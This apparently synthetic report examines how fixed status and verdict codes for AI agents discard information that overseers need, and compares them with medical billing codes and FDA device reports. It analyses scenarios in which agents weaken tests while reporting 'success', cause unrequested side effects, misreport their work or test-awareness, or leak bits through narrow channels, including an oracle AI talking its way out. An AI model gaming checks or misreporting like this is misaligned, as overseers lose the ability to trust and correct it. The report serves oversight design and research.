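# Closed output categories for AI agents and what they hide from overseers

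## What a closed output category is, and why medical coding is the comparison

A closed output category is one value from a list fixed in advance. A courier who must mark each parcel "delivered", "refused" or "nobody home" uses such a list. Software built on language models now reports in much the same way. It returns "completed" after finishing a piece of work, or "violation" after reading another program's log. The whole list of allowed values is the category set, and the value chosen for a given case is the code. Codes are easy to count and compare, and other software can act on them without interpreting prose. They also omit nearly everything else about the case, which matters a good deal when the reader needs to find out whether the software behaved as it should.

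### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, describes agent systems as able to plan and to take autonomous actions that affect real systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test to decide which products to catalogue. A product must be able to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, change its environment (which means having write access to a computer), and handle under-specified instructions across related tasks. It must also work through a high-level objective on its own, making at least three tool calls, which are requests from the model to another program to run a command or fetch a page.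 Requiring an agent to handle a range of tasks is too strict for this report, because the reports of an agent that only assigns billing codes raise the same problems.

The overseer is the person, organisation or program that must judge the agent's conduct from its outputs and records. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of interviews and analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four places an overseer can look: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working), its external actions, and its messages to other AI systems. These sources produce two kinds of document, traces and narratives. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's actions, tool calls and, if it is kept, written reasoning. A narrative is a free-text account of a case, such as the report an agent writes when it has finished.

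Most overseers get far less than that. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who hit a rate limit. The catalogue is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some products may record more than their developers disclosed. Still, a customer who buys one of those twelve may have little information about the agent beyond what it reports about itself.

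### Where fixed lists occur

Task statuses are the most common case. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, is supported by 20 of the 30 catalogued products. Its *Tasks* specification for long-running jobs allows five statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. Google Cloud documents a different list for agents' tasks, which also includes "rejected" for a task the agent has decided not to perform. MCP has no such status, so a refusal has to be reported as one of the other five.

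Menus of permitted actions are fixed lists too. Every browser agent in the catalogue works by clicking, typing and navigating, and the agents that businesses use for internal workflows tend to have even more restricted menus. Safety verdicts can also come from a fixed list. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Aegis that sits between a model and its tools and gives each tool call one of three decisions: allow, block, or pending, which sends the call to a human reviewer. The paper also reports results from a scanner that sorted 617 security findings from six open-source agent projects into a standard list of risk types, with 64% classed as "tool misuse". Incident forms use a list as well, since the person reporting has to choose a type of incident before describing what happened. Billing codes, discussed below, are by far the oldest of these lists.

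A menu of actions restricts what the agent may do. An agent with no delete command can't delete anything, whatever it later reports. A status list restricts what the agent may say about what it did, and a verdict list restricts what a second model may say about the agent. One product can combine these, as Aegis does when it returns "block", which gives a verdict and also stops the call. A flaw in an action menu can let the agent do something it shouldn't, whereas a wrong status or verdict changes nothing in the world but makes the record look fine. Oversight problems therefore come mostly from statuses and verdicts. Designers can force a model to stay on the list by blocking every token that would break the format, a technique called constrained decoding, but this doesn't make the model's choice from the list true.

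### Auditability and monitorability

Auditability is how far records allow someone to establish afterwards what happened and why. Nian and colleagues break it into five questions an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They write the result of a sound audit as V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), with one slot for each question. The middle slot, *ν*, is itself a closed category, "comply" or "violate", and the other four are included because that answer is of little use alone.

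Nian and colleagues use the running example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with altered text, and a human approved the second version. If the log records only that the agent read the records and sent an email, an auditor cannot tell this workaround from a clean run. Logging more events would not necessarily help. If a rule requires prior approval for a certain tool, and no relevant step in the log has a field for approvals, then the rule's outcome is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate", no matter how long the log is. As Nian and colleagues say, this is "not a deep result", but anyone who designs a log or a category set should keep it in mind.

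Monitorability is a monitor's ability to predict accurately some specified property of an agent's actions, a definition that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts from Guan and colleagues. The property that matters for oversight is misconduct, so here the term means how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what the agent shows. This depends heavily on what the monitor sees. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes evaluations that compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. The same agent can be easy to catch under one condition and hard to catch under another. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, treats seeing only the actions as the minimum, adequate for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient elsewhere. A monitor that receives only a status code has less than that minimum,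 because it does not see the actions.

A system can have the first property without the second, as the MCP status list shows. Say a client program asks a tool to migrate a database. The tool starts, hits an error, and returns a result with an error flag set to true. The task's status is still "completed", because the specification explicitly includes tool calls that returned an error under "completed" and reserves "failed" for errors in the messaging layer beneath the tool. This has some logic, since the request went through and an answer came back, but an overseer whose dashboard counts statuses sees a finished migration. Anyone who opens the result will see the error flag, so the record is good enough to establish what happened, but the status gives a monitor no reason to open it.

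*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) dates the present scheme to the July 2026 revision of the standard. An older definition of "failed", still in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit, included tool calls with an error flag. Those errors now fall under a different status, but the status names are the same, so a chart of failures that spans the change would show an improvement that did not happen.

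In this case, auditing also has a time limit. The server sets a lifetime for a task and may delete the task when it expires. The specification's examples use lifetimes of one minute and one hour. If the server deletes a task and the client has saved nothing, the evidence is lost and the overseer may have only its tally of statuses.

### From clinical note to payment

People have reduced rich records to short codes for well over a century. Medicine does this at the largest scale, with payments that depend on the codes and auditors who check them. *A Karnaugh map based approach towards systemic reviews and meta-analysis* (Hassan and Hassan, 2016) traces clinical coding to a scheme that Jacques Bertillon introduced in 1893 to count causes of death, which different places had recorded under different names. The scheme grew into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World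 Health Organization has run since 1948. The ICD later covered illnesses as well as deaths, and its uses expanded from counting to planning by hospital managers and governments, and to payment.

In a hypothetical case, a woman of 78 comes into hospital with a fever and a cough. The doctor writes a clinical note, called the narrative, which records pneumonia on the X-ray, long-standing heart failure, some confusion on the second night, and her daughter's remark that her mother had stopped taking her tablets. After the patient goes home, a clinical coder, who has probably never met her, reads the note and picks codes from the ICD, one for the main diagnosis and others for whatever else the rules count. The pneumonia and heart failure get codes, but the daughter's remark may well be left out of the coded record.

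A program called a grouper then takes the codes, together with the patient's age, sex and how she left the hospital, and assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment class for stays that should need similar resources. Researchers at Yale developed the original 467 groups in the 1970s to describe what a hospital produces. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has used them to set hospital payments since the early 1980s. Each group has a weight, and a higher weight means a larger payment. A second diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a group with a higher weight, so the line about heart failure may increase the hospital's payment whether or not the condition affected her care. England's health service has its own groups and grouper.

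The last step is the audit, in which someone working for the payer asks for the original note, codes it again and compares the results. If the note does not support a code that raised the payment, the payer can ask for the difference back. Researchers make the same comparison without money at stake. Hassan and Hassan summarise a review by Burns and colleagues of 25 British studies, 21 of which checked codes by reviewing case notes alone. The review found that primary diagnosis codes were 80.3% accurate. Those codes came from an established profession with published rules, so a short list of options is not enough reason to assume that an agent's status field is right.

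### How far the comparison holds

Medical coding closely resembles an agent's closed output categories in the respects that matter most for oversight. In both settings, someone reduces a detailed record to an entry on a list for a reader who was not there, such as an insurer who did not see the patient or an owner who did not watch the agent work. The party that supplies the code also has a stake in which code it is. Hospitals are paid according to the code, and after DRG payment began, the coded mix of cases drifted towards better-paid groups, a pattern known as DRG creep. An agent's developer may train it on a score that rises with every "success", or its vendor may charge per completed task, and either arrangement puts similar pressure on the choice of code.

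In one respect the agent's position is worse than the hospital's. In a hospital, a doctor treats the patient and writes the note, a coder codes it, a program groups the coded cases, and an auditor checks the results. Doctors and nurses also need the note to treat the patient, so its author has some reason beyond billing to get it right. A single model often does an agent's work, writes the account of it and picks the code, and the account may have no reader besides the overseer.

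In other respects, the agent's overseer has tools that a hospital auditor lacks. A developer can retrain a model and change how every copy of it reports, whereas a health system has to persuade thousands of coders to change. A developer can also run an agent again under different conditions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes tests that alter one input, measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, and then check whether a monitor can infer the change in reasoning behind it. A hospital auditor can't repeat the pneumonia patient's admission without her heart failure to see whether the coder would have written something different. But UK AISI warns that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a rerun may not show what the agent did in the original run.

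Software can also log every tool call in full, with its arguments and output, while a clinical note holds only what a busy doctor thought worth writing down. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, the system they built, added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call and produced signed records in which later tampering can be detected. Of the approaches to agent records that they surveyed, only two protected the evidence in any similar way. Many deployed agents do not yet keep complete logs.

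### A maintenance agent and its 1,000 tasks

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software. The agent updates libraries, fixes small bugs and tidies configuration files, and at the end of each task it must report one of two codes, "success" or "failure". It handles 1,000 tasks over several months. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What really happened | Tasks | Code reported |
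|---|---|---|
| Completed properly | 800 | success |
| Completed by weakening a test | 40 | success |
| Completed, with a side effect nobody requested | 20 | success |
| Partly done | 80 | failure |
| Failed | 50 | failure |
| Stopped because permission was unclear | 10 | failure |

A test here is a small program that checks whether other code works. Weakening a test means editing it until faulty code passes, so the 40 tasks in the second row ended with a passing test and a fault still in the code. An unrequested side effect might be that the agent finished its assigned task but also deleted a settings file that another team relied on. In the last row, the agent stopped at a step it was not clearly allowed to take.

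An investigator who read all 1,000 traces would arrive at the counts in the middle column. The overseer starts with the column on the right.

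## How much a fixed list tells an overseer, and how much it discards

That column reduces to two numbers, 860 successes and 140 failures. The overseer can read them without opening a trace and compare them with last month's figures or with those of another agent that does the same job. If the success rate drops from 86% to 70% in a week, the overseer knows that something has changed, though not what. A thousand written reports would contain far more information, but someone would have to read them and decide what to count before noticing such a change.

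### Comparing agents and months

Doctors make the same trade-off daily when they choose between codes and free text in medical records. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* (Ford, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) collects the reasons they give. Codes are easier to search and retrieve, and they let a clinician show that care met its targets. Clinicians use free text when no code quite fits or when the diagnosis is still in doubt. A clinician considering several diagnoses may code only the one that supports the chosen treatment, which makes the diagnosis look more certain than it was.

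Category counts alone can reveal a fair amount. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database called MAUDE for reports of medical devices that failed or may have hurt someone. Whoever files a report must pick an event type, such as death, injury or malfunction. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026) used 6,930 of these reports to compare four competing heart catheters and chart the reports by month. Deaths made up 3.2% of the reports on one system and 1.0% of those on another, while the share of injuries ranged from 29% to 72%.

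These percentages can't show which catheter is safest, because they are based on reports and don't account for how many patients had the procedure. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, raise the same objection to ranking AI-based devices by report counts. It also applies to agents, because a tally of failures means little unless the overseer knows how many tasks each agent took on and how hard they were.

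### Rules a program can check

Codes also give software something definite to test. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built a monitor for rules about the order of events, such as "an agent that receives a valid invoice must eventually pay it". They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds time to "and", "or" and "not". The invoice rule is □(invoice → ◇paid), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

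After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be satisfied. Once an invoice arrives, the remainder includes a payment until one occurs, however many steps that takes. If the remainder reduces to "false", the monitor returns "violated", and if it reduces to "true", the monitor returns "satisfied". Until then, the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet". The invoice rule can never come out as "violated", because a payment could still arrive later, so a company that wants to catch unpaid invoices has to write a deadline into the rule.

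The monitor needs a finite vocabulary of propositions, fixed in advance, and a labelling function that determines at each step which of them are true. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are sound, but only if the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition and never misses a relevant one.

Suppose the company forbids its maintenance agent to edit a test before a human approves. To check this rule, the monitor has to see each edit and approval, in order. If it saw only a single "success" at the end of the task, it would miss all 40 weakened tests. Fixed categories are much more useful for checking rules when they label the steps of a task than when they label only its outcome.

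The method works well with step labels. Alamdari and colleagues had language models look for rule violations in logs from three simulated settings: delivering packages, cooking a meal and doing simple science experiments. Some models judged the whole log directly against rules in plain English. Others only labelled events, and the monitor handled the reasoning about time. Labelling scored higher, and even small labellers beat the largest judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that their difficulty was tracking events over time.

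A further test with artificial logs supports this reading. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when two linked events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled a simple rule across long gaps but lost accuracy in the same way on a complicated one. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so current models may do better. The answers counted as correct came from the same monitor used in the winning arrangement, but with perfect labels, so any remaining errors in that arrangement were labelling errors. An overseer who adopts it should therefore worry mainly about who or what does the labelling, especially if it is the agent itself.

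### A narrow channel

A code leaves the agent very little room to communicate anything else. A choice from *k* values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two codes allow 1 bit, and the five statuses of the Model Context Protocol allow 2.3. A free-text report of 300 tokens (the word-pieces in which a model writes), from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 5,000 bits, which is ample room to flatter or mislead a reader or to pass hidden instructions to another agent.

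The idea of restricting an AI's answers for safety is older than today's language models. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Such a system could still influence people through its answers, and a capable enough one might talk its keepers into releasing it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models the extreme case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that gets its highest reward by escaping. It assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would lead to its release, so the oracle will choose such an output if one is available.

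One of their two remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list *L* of permitted answers. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to open the box. For longer answers, the designers would estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only messages shorter than *K*. (Their other remedy lets the oracle write at length, but rewards it only on occasions when nobody will read the answer.)

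The argument depends on conditions that most agents do not meet. The oracle's reward has to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the next answer. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Splitting the work between oracles brings back the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a designer who trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The designer asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message, even if every answer on the list is safe by itself.

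The maintenance agent reports 1,000 times. At one bit per report, its codes could carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. This is a poor secret channel, because using it would require many false reports, which even light checking ought to expose. But the bits add up, so a designer who relies on a narrow channel should count them over the agent's whole time in service.

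A more serious difference is that an oracle can only answer, whereas the maintenance agent has write access to the company's software. A short status list doesn't restrict what the agent puts in a configuration file. The agent can also lie through a narrow channel. Persuading a suspicious engineer that a weakened test was justified might take several paragraphs, but if the engineer only opens traces marked "failure", the agent can avoid the argument by reporting "success", which takes one bit.

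### What the two codes keep

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a measure for what a list discards. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before anyone reports on it. If *X* is the true situation in a task and *p*(*x*) is the share of tasks in situation *x*, the entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

In the formula, a rare situation has a large logarithm because it is surprising, but a small weight because it seldom occurs. The sum for the maintenance agent's 1,000 tasks is as follows.

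| What really happened | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed properly | 0.80 | 0.2575 | success |
| Completed by weakening a test | 0.04 | 0.1858 | success |
| Completed, with an unrequested side effect | 0.02 | 0.1129 | success |
| Partly done | 0.08 | 0.2915 | failure |
| Failed | 0.05 | 0.2161 | failure |
| Stopped because permission was unclear | 0.01 | 0.0664 | failure |
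| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.1302** | |

The true situation therefore carries 1.13 bits per task. If all six situations were equally common, it would carry log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, but the actual figure is well below that because most tasks went well.

Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty the code *Y* removes:

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*),

where H(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the overseer has seen the code. In this example each situation always gets the same code, and in that special case the mutual information equals the entropy of the codes themselves:

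−0.86 log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 = 0.187 + 0.397 = 0.58 bits.

The other 0.55 bits are gone. About 0.37 of them were distinctions within "success" and 0.18 were distinctions within "failure".

The shortcut works only because this imaginary agent follows its list perfectly. An agent that chose between two codes by tossing a coin would produce codes with a full bit of entropy but no information about its work, so variety in the codes is not evidence that a report is informative.

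### Why later analysis cannot restore a merged distinction

If an agent completes one task properly and weakens a test in another, but the overseer receives "success" for both, a program that sees only that label gets identical input in the two cases. However good the program or powerful the computer, it must return the same answer for both, or the same probability of each answer if it uses randomness.

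The general statement is the data-processing inequality. If *Z* is the result of any analysis that uses only the code *Y*, then

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*).

Processing a code can lose information but cannot add any. Likewise, if an agent summarizes its trace and then picks a code from the summary alone, the code can hold no more information about the trace than the summary does.

The limit applies only when the overseer analyses the codes alone. An overseer who also has timestamps, running costs or the edited files can look for the missing facts there. Outside knowledge helps less. If an earlier audit found that 7% of "success" reports concealed a problem, the overseer can estimate that about 60 of the present 860 do too, but can't tell from the codes which ones.

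### Sixty cases inside "success"

The two codes keep 52% of the information about what happened, but the 40 weakened tests and the 20 unrequested side effects, which an overseer most wants to find, are all coded as "success".

Before seeing any code, the overseer knows that a task has a 6.0% chance of being one of those 60. The reassuring code "success" raises that chance slightly, to 60 in 860, or 7.0%. The codes supply 0.013 of the 0.33 bits needed to determine whether a task is one of the 60, or about 4%, and only because "failure" happens to rule the problem out.

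Adding codes in the wrong place raises the number of bits per task without helping the overseer. A list that kept "success" whole and split "failure" into its three situations would carry 0.76 bits per task and still conceal all 60 cases. A list with only the codes "irregular" and "everything else" would carry 0.33 bits, but it would identify all 60 if the agent used it honestly. Entropy depends only on how often things happen, so it is the same whether a side effect was a stray blank line or a deleted settings file that stopped another team's work. A designer therefore has to decide which distinctions matter before counting bits.

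An agent can earn a perfect outcome score while breaking the rules it was given. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 on simulated airline customer service, where a run scores 1.0 if it reaches the right final result. A second model flagged 32 runs with that score for breaking procedure, and the paper's analysis confirmed 30. In some, the agent had offered compensation that policy did not allow, and in others it had misstated the rules on cancellation or insurance. The 30 cases don't give a rate for agents in general.

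### Codes against free text in medical records

Medical researchers have measured the loss by searching for the same patients in the codes and in the notes. Ford and colleagues reviewed 67 studies that used free text to find people with a particular condition. In the 19 studies that compared the methods directly, the median sensitivity, meaning the share of true cases that a search found, was 62% with codes alone and 78% with codes and text together. Text alone was not significantly more accurate than codes alone, so the gain came from combining them. The 19 studies often reported different measures, and Ford and colleagues want more studies before anyone treats the result as settled.

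Reading text can also produce more false alarms. In *Combining Free Text and Structured Electronic Medical Record Entries*, a search for respiratory infections that accepted a match in the codes, the cough-medicine prescriptions or the notes found 97–99% of cases. But only 1.8% of patients had such an infection, so a modest rise in false alarms halved the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who had one, compared with codes alone. Requiring both the text and the structured record to match raised the PPV to 52–54% but reduced the share of cases found to around 70%. Agent misconduct is probably rare too, so an overseer who replaces codes with a model that reads every narrative should expect a similar problem with false alarms.

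A fixed list also loses more of some kinds of information than others. Funston, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, compared 136 women who had ovarian cancer with 1,360 who did not, using records from the year before diagnosis. They looked for 17 symptoms and signs in the codes and in the notes, which GPT-4o read. Codes recorded bloating in 10% of the women with cancer, while notes recorded it in 51%. For loss of appetite, the figures were 0.7% and 36%. An abdominal mass, a much more definite finding, appeared about equally often in both.

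With codes alone, eight of the 17 features had a significant association with cancer, and with codes and notes together, 14 did. The six that were significant only with the notes included were mostly vague complaints such as fatigue, nausea and weight loss. GPT-4o also made mistakes, scoring 0.83 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed and false findings in 100 hand-checked notes. The percentages from the notes are therefore approximate, but the gap between 0.7% and 36% is too large for these errors to explain.

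All 17 features had codes, so the list did not force this loss. Staff wrote the symptom down, but nobody coded it. The maintenance agent's list, by contrast, has no code for a weakened test, so even a careful agent can't record one with it. An overseer who sees only codes can't tell these two faults apart, and they need different remedies. Adding a code helps when the list lacks one, but does much less when people already ignore the codes they have.

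Chuen, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Accuracy of International Classification of Diseases (ICD) Coding for Delirium*, traced where a diagnosis of delirium was lost between the chart and the code. Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness, which the pneumonia patient in the earlier example may have had on her second night, when she was confused. The researchers searched full charts from three Toronto hospitals and identified 108 older patients with delirium, of whom only 50 had the code for it. The discharge summaries of 67 patients contained the word "delirium", and 45 of those patients got the code. Only five of the other 41 did.

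Of the 58 missed patients, 36 had a summary in which the doctor left out the diagnosis, and the other 22 had one from which the coder failed to record it. Drowsy patients, who cause less disturbance on a ward than agitated ones, had much lower odds of getting the code. The code was nearly always right when it appeared, with a PPV of 94%, but its absence was weak evidence that a patient didn't have the condition.

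Codes can also be entered late. In British general practice records, *What evidence is there for a delay in diagnostic coding of RA* found a group of patients whose notes and prescriptions pointed to rheumatoid arthritis up to two years before the code appeared. Other codes are vague even though the text beside them is specific. *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors* (2025) could identify a specific source from the text for 31% of the infections whose source was "unspecific" in the coded data.

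The notes do not contain everything either. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (2026) searched the records of 580 patients for an inflammatory disease of the esophagus and found 203 apparent cases. Codes missed 30 of them, and a model reading the notes missed 45 that had a code. Nobody had checked these patients' charts by hand, so the 45 may include both coding errors and real cases that the model overlooked.

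### Deaths filed under other headings

The FDA's device reports are the closest parallel to an agent's incident log, because each has a narrative and an event type from a very short list, and the event type affects who reads the narrative. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) covers reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020. A program searched the database for phrases such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 reports that described a serious injury or death. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and about 139,000 as injury, malfunction or other, or with no event type.

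The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports that were not filed as deaths. In 23% of them, the patient had died according to the narrative, which implies about 31,552 such reports in the whole group. Those reports make up 17% of all the deaths found, whether filed correctly or not. An overseer needs the 17% figure because it estimates the share of deaths that a search of the "death" category would miss.

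Some of the 17% may be correctly categorized. The FDA requires the death category if the device may have caused or contributed to the death, or if the cause is unknown, so a death with a clearly unrelated cause can properly go in another category. An FDA spokesperson made a similar point to the trade news site MedTech Dive, saying that words like "death" need to be read in context, and added that the agency reviews all device reports. According to the study, however, the death category is the only one in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) likewise reported that the agency manually reviews every report that notes a death but lacks the capacity to do so for most others. Perhaps "review" can mean something less than a person reading the report. About 150,000 reports were arriving each month in 2021, and at that volume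 whether anyone reads a report can easily depend on whether its event type is correct.

Manufacturers wrongly file some reports as deaths and file some actual deaths under other categories. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI-based devices and found only two filed as deaths, both about users of a blood glucose monitor. Neither narrative gave a reason to blame the device. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had GPT-4.1 assign new event types to 1,841 reports on AI-based devices without seeing the manufacturers' choices. Its classifications differed from the manufacturers' on 119 reports, six of which involved the death category. It changed five of the six from "death" to another category. It changed the sixth from injury to death; that report described a stroke patient who stopped breathing during a scan and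 died. Four human reviewers all agreed with the model's classification of the sixth report and of three of the other five.

Researchers could find these errors only because the FDA stores the narrative next to the code. But some failures would not appear in either. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, since an 80% prediction should fail one time in five. An event type records what happened to one patient, so it can't show a fault that is visible only across the whole group.

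## Writing the list: how many categories, and which escape options

The maintenance agent's overseer misses some information because of the list itself, and a designer can fix that before the agent files any reports. The first choice is how many codes one case may have.

### One code or several

A task can go wrong in two ways at once. Suppose the maintenance agent does only half a job and also weakens a test. If the form allows only one code, the agent has to choose which problem to leave out.

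The advantages of a single code per task are that the shares add up to 100% and nobody counts a task twice. Cause-of-death statistics also use a single code. In Norway, a doctor enters the chain of events that led to a death, and software applies international rules to pick one underlying cause for the national figures. The registry keeps the other codes, which helps when the chosen one is vague. Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, found that 24% of deaths with an uninformative underlying cause had a more informative code elsewhere on the certificate, though that code was not necessarily the real cause.

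A form that accepts several codes still needs a maximum, which can matter a great deal. In January 2011 US Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses on a hospital claim from 9 to 24. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, studied the effect in 47.95 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals between 2008 and 2015. They counted condition categories, the broad disease groups into which Medicare sorts thousands of diagnosis codes to adjust for how ill a hospital's patients are.

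They used regression discontinuity, which fits one curve to the daily averages before the change and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the curves on the day of the change. Patients discharged just before and just after New Year should be much alike, so differences between them probably explain little of any sudden gap. The gap was 0.348 categories per discharge, an 18.4% rise from a base of about 1.89. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on patients' ages, which a longer form cannot affect, and found no meaningful jump.

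Patients did not become 18% sicker overnight, but the extra slots could hold real information about them. If someone had twelve secondary diagnoses, the old form had room for only nine, and the three left out were as true in December as in January. Coders could also fill the new slots with old or trivial conditions just because there was room.

To tell these apart, Sukul and colleagues tested how well the codes predicted an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. They used the C statistic, which compares every patient who came back with every patient who did not, and gives the share of these pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who came back. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

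| Discharges | C statistic without condition categories | With condition categories | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2011 | 60.9% | 64.7% | 3.8 points |
| After January 2011 | 60.4% | 65.1% | 4.7 points |

The categories improved prediction by 0.9 points more after the change than before it, which suggests that the additional codes were not all padding. But that is a small gain for an 18.4% rise, and Sukul and colleagues conclude that most of the rise came from changes in coding practice. The extra slots may not account for all of the 0.9 points either, because each row of the table covers several years, and many hospitals adopted electronic records during that time. Larger hospitals had larger jumps, either because they had more staff to fill the slots or because their patients had more to record. Penalties for high readmission rates also gave hospitals a motive to add diagnoses.

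A good compromise for an agent's list is one required outcome code plus a few yes-or-no flags for what the overseer most wants to know, such as whether the agent edited a test. The agent should have to answer every flag, because on a form with 24 optional slots, a missing code could mean either that nothing happened or that the agent stopped filling in the form.

### How fine to make the categories

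A third code, "completed with deviation", would take the maintenance agent's 40 weakened tests and 20 unrequested side effects out of "success". If the agent uses it honestly, the codes now carry

−0.80 log₂ 0.80 − 0.06 log₂ 0.06 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 = 0.90 bits

of the 1.13 bits per task, up from 0.58. The overseer also has 60 traces to open, where previously the same 60 were somewhere among 860.

| List | Bits kept, of 1.13 | Irregular tasks reported as "success" |
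|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.58 | 60 |
| Success, completed with deviation, failure | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same three codes, but the agent reports weakened tests as "success" | 0.72 | 40 |
| A separate code for each of the six situations | 1.13 | 0 |

In the third row, an agent that admits its side effects but hides its weakened tests still achieves almost half of the improvement in bits, even though the worst cases are reported as before. There is some reason to hope that agents will admit more than this. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that when three Claude 5.5 models cheated on coding tasks with impossible tests, they admitted it every time someone asked and almost never otherwise. Requiring an agent to choose between "success" and "completed with deviation" is a way of asking, though perhaps weaker than a direct question.

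Six codes would keep all the information in this example. Three codes still lose 0.23 bits, of which 0.18 distinguish tasks that were partly done, failed, or stopped because permission was unclear. A new code is worth adding if the overseer would act differently on seeing it. By that standard, stopping because permission was unclear probably deserves its own code, even though it covers only ten tasks, because an agent that stops to avoid overstepping has done what its owner wants, and calling that a failure is misleading.

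Every new code also changes the meaning of its neighbours. Australia used to have two payment groups for hospital stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and added a third for cases of minor complexity in 2015–16. Kumar, Hammond and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia*, give the figures. In that year the new group took about 40% of the stays, and the most serious group shrank from 12,974 stays to 5,793. The total number of stays in the sepsis groups rose by 31%, yet their estimated cost fell from 453 to 394 million Australian dollars. Anyone who followed only the top group would have seen serious sepsis fall by more than half in a year. (Australia also revised its coding standard for sepsis around then, so the new group may not explain all of the shift.)

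Some lists have more values than their users can tell apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models (language models that grade another model's output) on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The judges gave the same response different scores on different runs, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. A score from ten possible values can carry up to 3.3 bits, but a judge that gives everything an 8 or a 9 conveys at most 1 bit.

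### Naming a thing or deriving it from parts

The designer could also leave "completed with deviation" off the list and, if the agent's steps have their own codes, have a program derive it by looking for tasks with both "edited a test" and "test passed". In hospital data, explicit and derived categories can give very different results. Severe sepsis (sepsis with acute organ failure) has had explicit codes in the US version of the ICD since 2002. Researchers can count hospital stays with one of those codes, or they can look for stays with both a code for infection and a code for a failing organ.

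Bouza, Lopez-Cuadrado and Amate-Blanco (2016), in *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis*, did both with Spanish hospital records from 2006 to 2011 and put each stay in only one group.

| | Explicit code | Combination of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 138,517 | 84,329 |
| Two or more failing organs | 60% | 26% |
| Died in hospital | 54.5% | 29.4% |
| Yearly growth in incidence | 12.3% | 3.8% |

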